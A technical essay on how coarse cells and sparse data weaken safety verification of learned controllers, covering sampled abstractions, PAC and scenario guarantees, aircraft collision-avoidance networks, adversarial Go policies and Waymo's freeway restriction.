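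Peper and colleagues list deleting a loop without a certificate among the typical errors in building abstractions, and they offer two kinds of certificate. The first is a proof that repeatedly computes which part of the cell the system can still occupy after another step. If nothing is left after a fixed number of steps, every run must leave the cell. Suppose a cell covers gaps from 10 to 20 m and the cars draw apart at 5 to 10 m/s. After one step, only gaps above 15 m remain inside, and after two steps none do, so the engineer can delete the loop. For the undivided near cell, the remaining part never shrinks, so the loop stays.

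The other certificate is statistical. If N runs start at random points in the cell and all leave within K steps, then with confidence 1 − γ the chance of leaving within K steps is at least γ^(1/N). Peper and colleagues use 469 runs of 50 steps, which gives 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of starting points lead out of the cell. At the same confidence, 20 runs would guarantee only 79 per cent, and one run only 1 per cent. In the near cell, about nine of the 469 runs would still be inside after 50 steps, so the certificate would correctly fail.

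Deleting loops is tempting because it can increase the share of safe cells that are verified. Using their tighter method of computing transitions, Peper and colleagues raised that share from 20 to 40 per cent for the simple vehicle by deleting certified loops.

Deleting a cell's loop to itself changes the meaning of "next", even when the deletion is justified. If the system takes six steps to cross a cell and the loop is gone, the next cell on the graph is where the system will be after six steps, not one. Nejati and colleagues therefore exclude claims about the next step when they merge several steps into one arrow.

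The formula about cell 25 probably depends on such a deletion. For it to hold literally, the pen would have to leave the starting cell in a single time step from every point inside it, which is unlikely with only 28 cells. The formula more likely means that cell 25 is the first cell the pen enters after leaving the starting cell. The companion paper does not mention deleting loops, and its similar formula about cell 4 is false. If this reading is right, none of the six published verdicts follows from a sound graph alone.

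### Model error where data are thin

A proof about a learned model carries over to the real system only within the model's error, which Yang and colleagues cover with the margin ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the entropy threshold, for which the group uses the same letter elsewhere.)

Their Proposition 1 confirms an arrow if the predicted next states all lie at least ε inside one target cell. But a safety proof also depends on which arrows are absent, and the proposition does not apply to cells like the near one, whose next states spread over several regions. The general remedy is to widen each reachable set by ε on all sides and draw an arrow to every cell the widened set touches.

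For the value of ε, the proposition relies on Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification*, who compute error bounds in two ways, depending on what is already known about the original system. One of them uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. In general, if the model's error is at most e at every sample, and the nearest sample to a state x is a distance d away, then

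error at x ≤ e + (L_Φ + L_f) · d,

where L_Φ and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the network and of the true dynamics. The bound grows with the distance to the nearest sample, so it is weakest in sparse regions.

In the car example, if the samples form a regular grid within each band, and 1 m and 1 m/s each count as one unit of distance, every state in the far band is within 0.24 units of a sample and every state in the near band is within 0.82. For constant-speed motion, L_f is about 1.6. If L_Φ is also about 1.6 and e is 0.1, the error bound is about 0.9 in the far band and 2.7 in the near band. Real samples leave larger gaps than a regular grid, so the actual bounds would be higher.

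A bound of 2.7 weakens the proof for the small cell, which covers gaps of 15 to 20 m. After one second, the gap can be anywhere from about 12 to 28 m, so the cars still cannot collide within that second. But the closing speed can be anywhere from −7.7 to 2.7 m/s, so the cars may start to approach each other, and the proof for all later seconds fails.

The difficulty is L_f, which describes the real system. An engineer who has the equations of motion can calculate it. Without them, the samples give only a lower estimate, because the dynamics may change steeply between two samples without affecting either. Handwriting has no known equations, and Yang and colleagues give no value of ε for their handwriting models. Their verdicts therefore apply only to the networks, not to the people who drew the shapes.

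### Repeated alarms from the same cell

A false alarm is harmless only if people keep investigating alarms. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where static analysis tools search program code for bugs without running it. In *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, Guo and Engler followed 2,125 reports from one such tool between 2006 and 2007. After developers had marked a report in a file as a false alarm, they examined 56 per cent of the reports in that file from the next scan, compared with 67 per cent after they had marked one as a real bug.

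The decline was steeper for the two types of report with the highest rates of false alarms. Developers examined 72 per cent of these reports from the first scan but only 37 and 41 per cent of those from later scans. These figures are correlations, and developers who had examined nothing in a file the previous time were even less likely to examine its next reports, at 50 per cent. Still, a coarse cell that keeps producing the same alarm resembles a type of report with a poor record. Seven eighths of the states in the near cell cannot lead to a collision within a second, so an engineer who checks a few states may well conclude that the alarm is false and miss the ones that do lead to a collision.

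## What a coarse cell does to the verdict when transitions are estimated from samples

Engineers often have no equations from which to compute reachable sets, only recordings or a simulator. They can still build a graph by drawing an arrow from one cell to another whenever a sampled step goes that way. The main danger is then a missed accident rather than a false alarm. If no sample includes the step that leads to an accident, the graph has no arrow for it, and the model checker reports that the system is safe.

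### A missing arrow in a well-filled cell

The undivided near cell of the car example covers gaps below 20 m and holds 300 of the 10,000 recorded samples. The recording is of ordinary driving without an accident, so none of these samples leads to a collision within a second, whereas about 38 would if they were spread evenly over the cell. All 300 lie in the seven eighths of the cell from which the cars cannot collide that soon. The graph therefore has no arrow from the near cell to a collision, and the verdict is "safe" even for a car 5 m behind its leader and closing at 8 m/s.

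Smaller cells would show where data is missing, although they would not supply it. Every car with a gap below 5 m and a closing speed above 5 m/s collides within a second, so with no collisions recorded, the cell for those states must be empty. An engineer who counts the samples per cell would see a zero there. The large cell hides this because it contains 300 samples, more than the 219 in a typical cell of the far band.

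A single recorded collision changes the verdict from safe to unsafe for the whole cell, including cars that are falling back, so the false alarms seen with computed transitions return. Each transition in a sampled graph was observed, but a path of several transitions may not match any real run. A reported violation may therefore still be false, and with sampled transitions a reported proof may be false too.

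### How many samples a rare step needs

If a transition has probability p of appearing in each sample, N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. Seeing it at least once with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/p samples, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Probability of the step | Chance that 10,000 samples miss it | Samples for 95% confidence of seeing it |
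|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 299,572 |

In the car example, only 3 per cent of the recorded samples are in the near cell, so a dangerous step that occurs once in 300 visits to that cell has a 0.01 per cent chance of appearing in any one sample. There is a 37 per cent chance that the recordings don't include it.

Even if 300 independent visits to a cell produce no failure, we can only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If 1,000 cars each enter the near cell once a day, a rate of 1 per cent would mean ten collisions a day.

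Peper and colleagues use this calculation for their statistical certificate for deleting self-loops, but in their worked example, which has 100 runs of 10 steps, they enter the number of steps where the formula needs the number of runs. They therefore report that at least 79 per cent of starting points leave the cell, while the formula gives 97.7 per cent. The error is harmless there because it understates the guarantee, but with 1,000 steps per run it would overstate it.

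All of these numbers hold only for independent samples, but successive steps of one run are not independent. In *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023) point out that independent transitions have to come from independent runs, so an engineer may have to discard large parts of each run. Ten thousand samples from 50 drives can therefore contain far less evidence about rare steps than the table indicates.

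### PAC guarantees, step by step

A PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct", has two parameters. One is the permitted error μ, the probability of a step that the graph lacks. The other, δ, is the chance that the samples were so unrepresentative that the real error exceeds μ. Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021) show in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* how to build an abstraction with such a guarantee:

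1. Divide the state space into n cells and choose k possible actions.
2. For each cell, choose a probability distribution that can produce any state in the cell.
3. For each cell and action, draw M states from that distribution and simulate one step from each.
4. Draw an arrow to every cell in which one of these steps ends.

The value of M comes from a worst-case count. If a set of arrows omits steps with a total probability above μ, the chance that M samples all avoid those steps is at most e^(−μM). There are 2ⁿ possible sets of arrows out of a cell, and nk pairs of cell and action, so the chance that anything goes wrong is at most nk · 2ⁿ · e^(−μM). Setting this equal to δ gives

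M = (1/μ) · (n ln 2 + ln(nk/δ)).

Devonport and colleagues test their method on a ship that must reach a dock within two minutes without hitting either of two obstacles. With 3,375 cells, 64 actions, μ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 23,655 samples for each cell and action. That is about 5.1 billion simulated steps in total, and building the model took 18 hours.

The "one in a million" refers only to δ. For each cell and action, the graph may still lack arrows for up to a tenth of the steps, and those steps may all start in the dangerous part of the cell. If the engineer samples the near cell of the car example uniformly, the graph could lack the arrows from a dangerous region covering 9 per cent of the cell without violating the guarantee.

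That outcome is very unlikely in practice, because 23,655 uniform samples would, with 95 per cent confidence, include any given step whose probability is above about 0.013 per cent. The formula's guarantee is much weaker because it covers every possible set of arrows at once. But if the distribution resembles ordinary driving, the probability of the dangerous region can easily fall below 0.013 per cent, in which case neither the guarantee nor the large number of samples offers much protection.

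Coarse cells make this worse even when the engineer controls the simulator, because the procedure draws the same number of samples in every cell, whatever its size. In the density-driven partition of the car example, the near cell is 16 times as large as a cell in the far band, so its simulated samples would be one-sixteenth as dense. The simulated data would therefore be sparse near the leader, as the recordings were.

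The guarantee also weakens as a run gets longer. Devonport and colleagues show that a run of m steps behaves as planned with probability at least (1 − μ)^m. A two-minute run at five seconds per step has 24 steps, so with μ = 0.1 the guaranteed probability is 0.9^24, or about 8 per cent. Their controller probably does far better than this bound, since it covers more than 92 per cent of the state space and both plotted runs reach the dock.

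Even this number is in doubt. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) argue in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* that joining uniformly sampled steps into longer runs violates the assumptions of the PAC bound, because a system does not enter a cell at a uniformly random point. In the car example, a follower that enters the near cell from beyond 20 m must be closing in, and at constant speed it will eventually collide, but in half of the uniform samples from that cell the cars are drawing apart.

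### A bound on everything unseen

Peper and colleagues describe a certificate for the graph as a whole. They draw 10,000 states uniformly from the state space of their simple vehicle, which they divide into 1,000 cells, and simulate one step from each. They then count how often each transition occurs. If many transitions occur only once, there are probably many others that have not occurred yet. The number seen exactly once, c₁, divided by the number of samples N, is a standard estimate of the total probability of all unseen transitions. A margin for chance turns the estimate into an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

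c₁/N + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/N).

For 95 per cent confidence and c₁ = 12, this gives 0.0935, so the unseen transitions have a total probability below 0.1. The value 12 is assumed, and a real count would probably be higher with only ten samples per cell on average. The count hardly affects the result, because the second term contributes 0.092 and depends only on N and δ. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 850,000 samples.

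The guide also concludes that the graph contains every transition with a probability of at least 10 per cent. This example has no such transitions. Each of the 1,000 cells receives 0.1 per cent of the uniform samples, so no transition can have a probability above 0.1 per cent.

A bound of 0.1 is also too loose for the two cars. The states that lead to a collision within a second make up 3.1 per cent of the state space, so a graph without any arrow to a collision could satisfy the bound. Uniform sampling would almost certainly find these states, but recordings may miss them. The bound holds for recordings as well, provided the samples are independent.

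Coarsening the cells never makes this certificate harder to obtain. When two cells merge, some transitions merge too, and a transition seen once may become part of one seen often, so the count c₁ can only fall or stay the same. A partition with a single cell has only one transition, from the cell to itself, so no transition is left unseen. A good certificate therefore does not show whether the cells separate dangerous states from harmless ones.

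### A comparison on a power grid

In *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) compared a PAC method developed by Xue and colleagues with a method that uses the system's equations. They also tested a method of their own, based on what they call a robust scenario approach. The system is a model of a power network with three generators. After a sudden rise in demand, the controller must bring the frequency back close to 60 Hz without letting it fall below 59.1 Hz. Each method returns the set of grid states from which its controller is predicted to succeed. The PAC method ran with the permitted error and δ both set to 1 per cent.

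| Method | States accepted | Accepted by this method but not by the model-based one | Share of the model-based set covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 252,976 | 0 | 100% |
| PAC | 246,424 | 1,079 | 97.0% |
| Robust scenario | 230,760 | 0 | 91.2% |

The 1,079 states are 0.44 per cent of those the PAC method accepted. Kazemi and colleagues write that some were accepted wrongly and work through one example. In the PAC abstraction, the chosen input leads from the example state to a safe one under any disturbance. But when both disturbances take their largest values, the real system moves to a state outside the set from which the controller can succeed.

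The comparison does not show how many of the 1,079 are wrong, because the model-based method is conservative and may have rejected some safe states. Leaving the accepted set means that the controller no longer has a proven plan, not necessarily that the frequency falls below 59.1 Hz.

The counterexample lies close to the edge of the state space on two of the three axes and requires both disturbances to be at their limits. Random sampling rarely produces this combination, so it can easily fall within a permitted error of 1 per cent.

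### The scenario approach

In the scenario approach, an engineer replaces a condition on infinitely many situations with the same condition on N sampled ones, called scenarios, and bounds the chance that a new scenario will violate it. The bound depends on the size of the smallest subset of samples that would have led to the same solution.

Coppola and colleagues applied the scenario approach to abstractions in 2023. They sample whole runs and record the sequence of cells in each. The states of their graph are short sequences, such as "far, middle, near", and an arrow leads from one sequence to another if the end of the first matches the start of the second. The scenario bound then limits the probability that a new run will contain a sequence that is not in the samples. The bound is tight if a few common sequences account for all the samples, and loose if almost every run adds a new one.

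Using whole runs avoids the problem of joining separate steps, but the guarantee still depends on how the engineer draws the starting states. Coppola and colleagues state that it covers only behaviours with a positive probability under that distribution. In the car example, it leaves out permanent tailgating because that requires a closing speed of exactly 0, which a random draw never produces. In their 2024 paper, they add that without further knowledge of the system, the samples support no conclusions about longer runs.

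Kazemi and colleagues use scenarios differently, to obtain a guarantee that covers the whole state space. For each cell and input, they look for a bound on how far the next state can be from the next state of the cell's centre. The bound must hold for every state in the cell and every disturbance. They check it on 3,290 samples in the power network and require each sample to satisfy it by a margin, derived from a Lipschitz constant, that is wide enough to cover the states between samples. The remaining 1 per cent is the chance that the whole abstraction is invalid, rather than the part of the state space where it may be wrong.

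This explains why the robust scenario method accepts fewer states. The method also took about three and a half days to run on the power network with a fixed grid. Its guarantee depends on a Lipschitz constant, which Kazemi and colleagues estimate by fitting a distribution to the steepest changes they find between pairs of samples and extrapolating to the maximum. They note that the estimate reaches the true value only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so the margin can be too narrow.

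### Probability intervals in place of arrows

When the system is partly random, engineers often estimate a Markov model, in which every transition has a probability. The simplest estimate of that probability is the share of samples that make the transition. In a coarse cell, this share is an average that may not describe any of the cell's states. With uniform samples, the estimated chance of a collision within a second is 12.5 per cent for the near cell, but at constant speed an eighth of its states are certain to lead to a collision in that time and the rest have no chance of one.

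An interval Markov model gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability, and a verifier assumes the worst probabilities within these bounds. Nazeri, Soudjani, Mathiesen and Abate build such a model from data in their work on factored abstractions. They first draw a box around the observed next state of each sample, using a known Lipschitz constant to make the box large enough to contain the next state from every other point in the cell under the same random disturbance. They count the boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell to get its lower bound, and all the boxes that touch it to get its upper bound. They then widen both bounds to allow for sampling error.

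How much they have to widen them depends on the number of samples. If no box touches the target, the upper bound is 1 − b^(1/N), where N is the number of samples from the starting cell and b is the chance of error allowed for each bound. Their model of a pendulum has a grid of 200 by 200 cells and needs about 97 million bounds. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them together, b must be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The formula then gives these upper bounds for a step along one axis that no sample suggests:

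| Samples from the cell | Upper bound on the unseen step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 25,000 | 0.09% |

The model therefore never treats an unseen step as impossible, and in poorly sampled cells it treats such steps as quite likely. In the experiments, Nazeri and colleagues could guarantee that the controller would swing the pendulum upright with a probability of 49 per cent using 1,000 samples for each cell and action, and 91 per cent using 25,000. All cells received equal numbers of samples, so the experiments do not test how well the method works with uneven data.

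Factoring the model makes better use of the samples by estimating separate probabilities along each axis rather than one for every combination of coordinates. This requires the random disturbances on the axes to be independent. For a vehicle steering around an obstacle, 1,000 samples per cell and action gave a guarantee of 27 per cent with a factored model, compared with 0.09 per cent for an unfactored one.

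In a density-driven partition, the main problem is the size of the near cell rather than its sample count. Such a partition tends to even out the counts, so the near cell, with 300 samples, is about as well filled as the others. Because some states in the cell lead to a collision, every sample's box must extend to the collision region, even if the sample comes from a car that is falling back. All 300 boxes touch that region and none lies inside it, so the interval runs from 0 to 100 per cent, which is correct but useless for proving anything.

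Without the boxes, 300 visits with no collision would suggest a risk of at most about 1 per cent for every state in the cell, including the one where the car is 5 m behind its leader and closing at 8 m/s, which is certain to end in a crash. The boxes prevent this mistake only if the Lipschitz constant is right, and Nazeri and colleagues assume it is known.

The method can also prove less about long periods because every transition has a positive upper bound on its probability. If the model allows a 2.1 per cent chance of collision at every step, the guaranteed chance of avoiding one for 100 steps is only 12 per cent, and it approaches zero as the period grows. Nazeri and colleagues note that some requirements become trivial for this reason, and provide a test to identify them in advance.

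### Groupings learned from visited states

A neural network can also learn to group states into cells. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) run a controller trained by reinforcement learning and train a second network, an encoder, to assign each visited state to one of finitely many codes. These codes serve as cells, and the method learns the transition probabilities between them at the same time. A standard model checker can then analyse the resulting model.

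Delgrange and colleagues measure the abstraction's error with a loss L, the difference between the true and learned probabilities of the next code, averaged over states in proportion to how often the controller visits them. For a given event, such as reaching a goal, the average difference between its discounted probability in the real system and in the model is at most γL/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives less weight to events further in the future.

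The bound for individual states is much weaker. If two states s₁ and s₂ share a code, their probabilities of the event can differ by up to

γL/(1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time the system spends in state s. The reason is simple. If an average error is A, a state with a weight of 1 per cent could have an error of 100A while all the others have none. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.00001, the formula gives:

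| Share of time spent in each of the two states | Largest difference between their probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 2 |

A difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so the last row gives no information. A state visited one time in a thousand could be certain to fail while another with the same code is certain to succeed. The problem is usually worse in a continuous state space, because the share of time spent in any exact state is zero.

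Estimating such a small loss to within 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence also takes about 219 million steps, according to the sample-size formula of Delgrange and colleagues. An error of 0.0001 in L alone shifts the average bound by 0.01.

The method gives rare states some protection because states with different labels, such as "collision" and "no collision", never share a code. But a car that will collide in one second does not yet have the label "collision", so it can share a code with a car that is in no danger.

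The other feature is that training selects stored steps with seldom-used codes more often. Delgrange and colleagues do this because, on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the encoder ended up using only two codes when it trained on a uniform selection of steps. This counteracts the pull towards common states, but a state's priority depends on how common its code is, not on how common the state itself is. A rare dangerous state that the encoder has already grouped with common ones therefore gets no extra priority.

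Engineers can group the internal states of a network in the same way. Delgrange and colleagues cite 2020 work by Carr, Jansen and Topcu, who used an autoencoder to turn the hidden states of recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, into a finite set. Such a grouping generally assigns any new hidden state to a group, even if the state is unlike anything in the training runs. The new state then receives the transition probabilities of the states already in that group. Unless the engineer also checks how far the new state lies from the others, nothing in the model shows that data on it is missing.

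## Checking whether networks fail where data are thin

A density-driven partition gives its weakest verdicts about sparse regions. How much that matters depends on how networks behave there, and three different claims are easy to confuse:

- Networks make errors more often where their training data are thin.
- The errors they make there do more harm.
- Verifiers have missed such errors because their cells were too coarse there.

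There is reasonable evidence that networks make errors more often where data are thin, but most of it comes from images and games, and thin data are rarely the only possible cause. The evidence on harm is much weaker. There is no direct evidence for or against the claim about verifiers.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues studied a proposed version that replaces its lookup table with 45 small neural networks. The state has so few variables that researchers can search the state space almost exhaustively, which makes these networks a good place to look for rare failures. There are also two simplified versions for research. VerticalCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises turns.

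Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, tested VerticalCAS one piece of advice at a time. They call advice "safeable" if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, a stronger or reversed instruction can still prevent a collision. A counterexample is a state in which the network gives unsafeable advice although a safeable option exists. They divided the regions where this could happen into 42,032 slices, and a verification tool found a counterexample in 3,957 of them, or 9.4 per cent (the paper prints 9.14). In two thirds of these, the network's advice was "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to do anything.

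The tool stops at the first counterexample in each slice, so the thousands it found do not measure how large the faulty regions are. Many lie on the boundary between advice to climb and advice to descend, where the requirement forces the network to switch at one exact point, which Julian and colleagues consider too strict. Their definition of safeable also uses the worst case for how long the two aircraft stay close horizontally. At a counterexample, the network's advice therefore no longer guarantees safety, but the aircraft would not necessarily collide.

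To check whether the aircraft would collide, a verifier has to follow the network and the aircraft together over time. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) did this for both research versions, using 653,600 cells for VerticalCAS and 74.1 million for HorizontalCAS, with smaller cells near a collision. Neither system could reach a collision cell, and HorizontalCAS kept the aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart, more than the 500 ft needed. However, the HorizontalCAS proof holds only for speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. When the researchers made the speeds equal, they could no longer prove safety.

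In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves and obtained what they describe as the first sound guarantees for the whole loop. They point out that Julian and Kochenderfer check the aircraft only at separate instants, so a collision between two checks could go unnoticed. Clavière and colleagues' method also covers the time between checks. In their scenario, an intruder appears 8,000 ft away at the same altitude. They divided the starting states into 198,764 cells of equal size and split the cells they could not prove safe up to two more times. They proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states. The rest could be dangerous or false alarms.

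Two years later, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the networks safe at every speed in their operating range but found collisions, usually in less than a minute. They rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network, searched backwards from collisions, and replayed any failure on the original networks without rounding. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. In one failure, the equipped aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

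| Study | Networks | Start of the encounter | Speed of equipped aircraft | Speed of intruder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 80 s before vertical separation ends, or at the edge of sensor range | 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s | Proved safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | ACAS Xu | 8,000 ft apart, same altitude | 700 ft/s | 600 ft/s | 90.3% of starting states proved safe |
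| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu | More than 60,760 ft apart | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | Real collisions found |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu with rounded states | More than 60,760 ft apart | 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | Proved safe |

The partial proof and the collisions do not contradict each other. Clavière and colleagues left 9.7 per cent of their starting states unproved and considered only one pair of speeds. Bak and Tran also ran random simulations, and in the failures at constant altitude the equipped aircraft averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s, which is far from 700 and 600. (One sentence in their paper has the slow and fast aircraft the wrong way round.)

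The starting conditions also differ, as Clavière and colleagues begin with no turn in progress. An aircraft that has been reacting to an intruder since 60,760 ft may already be turning when the distance falls to 8,000 ft, in which case the system uses a different one of its 45 networks. A proof that starts at 8,000 ft with no turn does not cover this case.

Bak and Tran's own proof is also limited, because it applies only to the system with rounding. They note that the original networks could still be unsafe even if the rounded system is safe. The two can give different advice for a state between grid points, so an engineer who wants to rely on the proof has to use the rounded version in flight.

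### Training data near the collisions

The aircraft networks learned from a table, not from logged flights. Engineers build such a table by choosing a grid of states and computing the best advice at each grid point. The HorizontalCAS table has 21.8 million states, formed from 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings, 81 times and five previous advisories. Near-collisions are rare in the air, but the table includes them as systematically as harmless encounters.

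The table may even be densest where collisions happen. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so neighbouring points are 157 ft apart at 1,000 ft from the aircraft and 7,854 ft apart at 50,000 ft. Recordings of ordinary driving have the opposite pattern, with few samples close to the car ahead.

The causes that Bak and Tran suspect also have little to do with thin data. In one collision, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 ft, which is too late. This is in a sense a failure at the edge of the data, since the networks have no training data beyond that distance, but the range was a design decision, and more samples within it would not make the aircraft turn earlier.

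Another collision follows a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch happens just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input scale, so a tiny movement causes a huge change in the input. A better encoding of angles would probably do more to fix this than additional data.

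Some faults in VerticalCAS may come from its table. Counterexamples after a "clear of conflict" advisory are most common about seven seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. According to Julian and colleagues, the table tends to give "clear of conflict" when a collision is imminent and unavoidable, so they use its advice from the six-second mark for all of the last six seconds. A network that copies the table accurately could inherit similar faults just before the six-second mark.

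The collisions are also rare in the sense that random simulation seldom finds them. Bak and Tran drew starting states uniformly and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two cases. At constant altitude, they found an average of 17.07 collisions per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were also changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07, or one in 21 million. This is partly because most random intruders never come close. But the simulations also missed whole types of failure. At constant altitude, the fastest equipped aircraft in any simulated collision flew at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s.

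The simulations sample the state space uniformly, so these numbers measure how much of the space the failures occupy, not how many training points are near them. HorizontalCAS reproduces the table's advice 97.9 per cent of the time and VerticalCAS 94.9 per cent, but Julian and Kochenderfer do not relate the remaining errors to the spacing of the table. An engineer with the original table could count the points around each collision and compare that number with the number around random states. Without this comparison, the aircraft studies are strong evidence that networks have rare failures but very weak evidence that thin data cause them.

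### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Game-playing programs provide better evidence because their training data are uneven. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, learns from games against itself, so its data include many positions that two strong players reach and few that neither would allow.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it does not play Go well by normal standards. In its best-known strategy, it lets KataGo form a ring of stones and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it can no longer save the stones. Human experts learned to win in the same way without help from a computer.

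Thin data are a plausible explanation, because the positions look unlike those in normal games between strong players. If thin data were the whole explanation, adding the missing positions to the training data should solve the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with three versions of KataGo: one trained on hand-constructed positions of this kind, one trained repeatedly against new attackers, and one with a different network architecture. Some of these defences worked against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other variants of the ring.

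This result has two possible explanations. The region of unusual positions may be so large that the added examples left most of it empty, in which case low density would still be a useful warning sign. Or the network may judge ring-shaped groups by a faulty rule that a limited number of examples does not correct. A region could then look well sampled after the repair and still be unsafe.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for rare catastrophic failures in reinforcement-learning agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated humanoid. Random testing could miss failures entirely, even with as much computation as the training had used. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict failures from the records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, and tested the final agent where the model predicted failure was likely. This method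 found failures in minutes to hours instead of days.

These failures were rare, but the prediction works because weaker versions of the agent had already failed in similar situations, so the training records contained relevant data. Someone judging a partition therefore has reason to keep the failures from early training and check which cells they fall into, even if the final agent seldom visits those cells.

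### Accuracy in small groups

Researchers can directly compare an image classifier's error rates on common and uncommon groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network on photographs of celebrities to tell whether a person is blond. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 (less than 1 per cent) showed blond men. The network classified 94.8 per cent of all test images correctly, but only 41.1 per cent of those showing blond men.

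This is clear evidence of more errors in a small group, but the group's size is not the only possible cause. Most blond people in the data are women, so a network can do well on average by treating signs of gender as signs of hair colour. That shortcut fails for blond men. An equally small group that fits the general pattern might have caused no trouble. The equivalent in a control problem would be a rare state that requires the opposite action from nearby common states, such as having to brake hard on an otherwise empty road.

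Such errors go unnoticed because rare states have little effect on average accuracy. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, give the example of a network that estimates where a driver is looking. In their simulated test images, the driver's head angle varies evenly over a range of 60 degrees. At the extremes one eye is barely visible, and the network may misjudge the gaze. Suppose it is always wrong within 2 degrees of either end and always right elsewhere. Its accuracy would still be 93 per cent, and an engineer who saw only this figure would not know that the network fails whenever the driver turns far to one side.

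Fahmy and colleagues use the example to motivate their method and do not measure the effect. In their experiments, they grouped the images that six networks misclassified by the likely cause of the error, then retrained the networks with new images similar to each group. Accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points. This suggests that missing data were part of the problem, but the researchers chose the new images for their resemblance to known errors, not to fill sparse regions.

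None of this shows that errors in sparse regions do more harm. Standard accuracy measures cannot show it, because they give every error the same weight. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h whose network misses a pedestrian. The car has a full minute to correct the mistake if the pedestrian is 500 m away and no time if the pedestrian is directly in front, but standard measures count one error in either case.

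To test the claim about harm, researchers would need to measure how serious each error is, for example by the remaining distance to a collision, and compare the results across regions of different data density. The Go attacks cannot replace this comparison because the attackers were trained to win, and that training favored errors that made KataGo lose over harmless ones.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

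Driverless cars on public roads can also perform well on average yet repeatedly run into trouble in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Campbell (2026) adds in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

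Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Its own analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This average combines places with different crash rates, and the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes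 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin.

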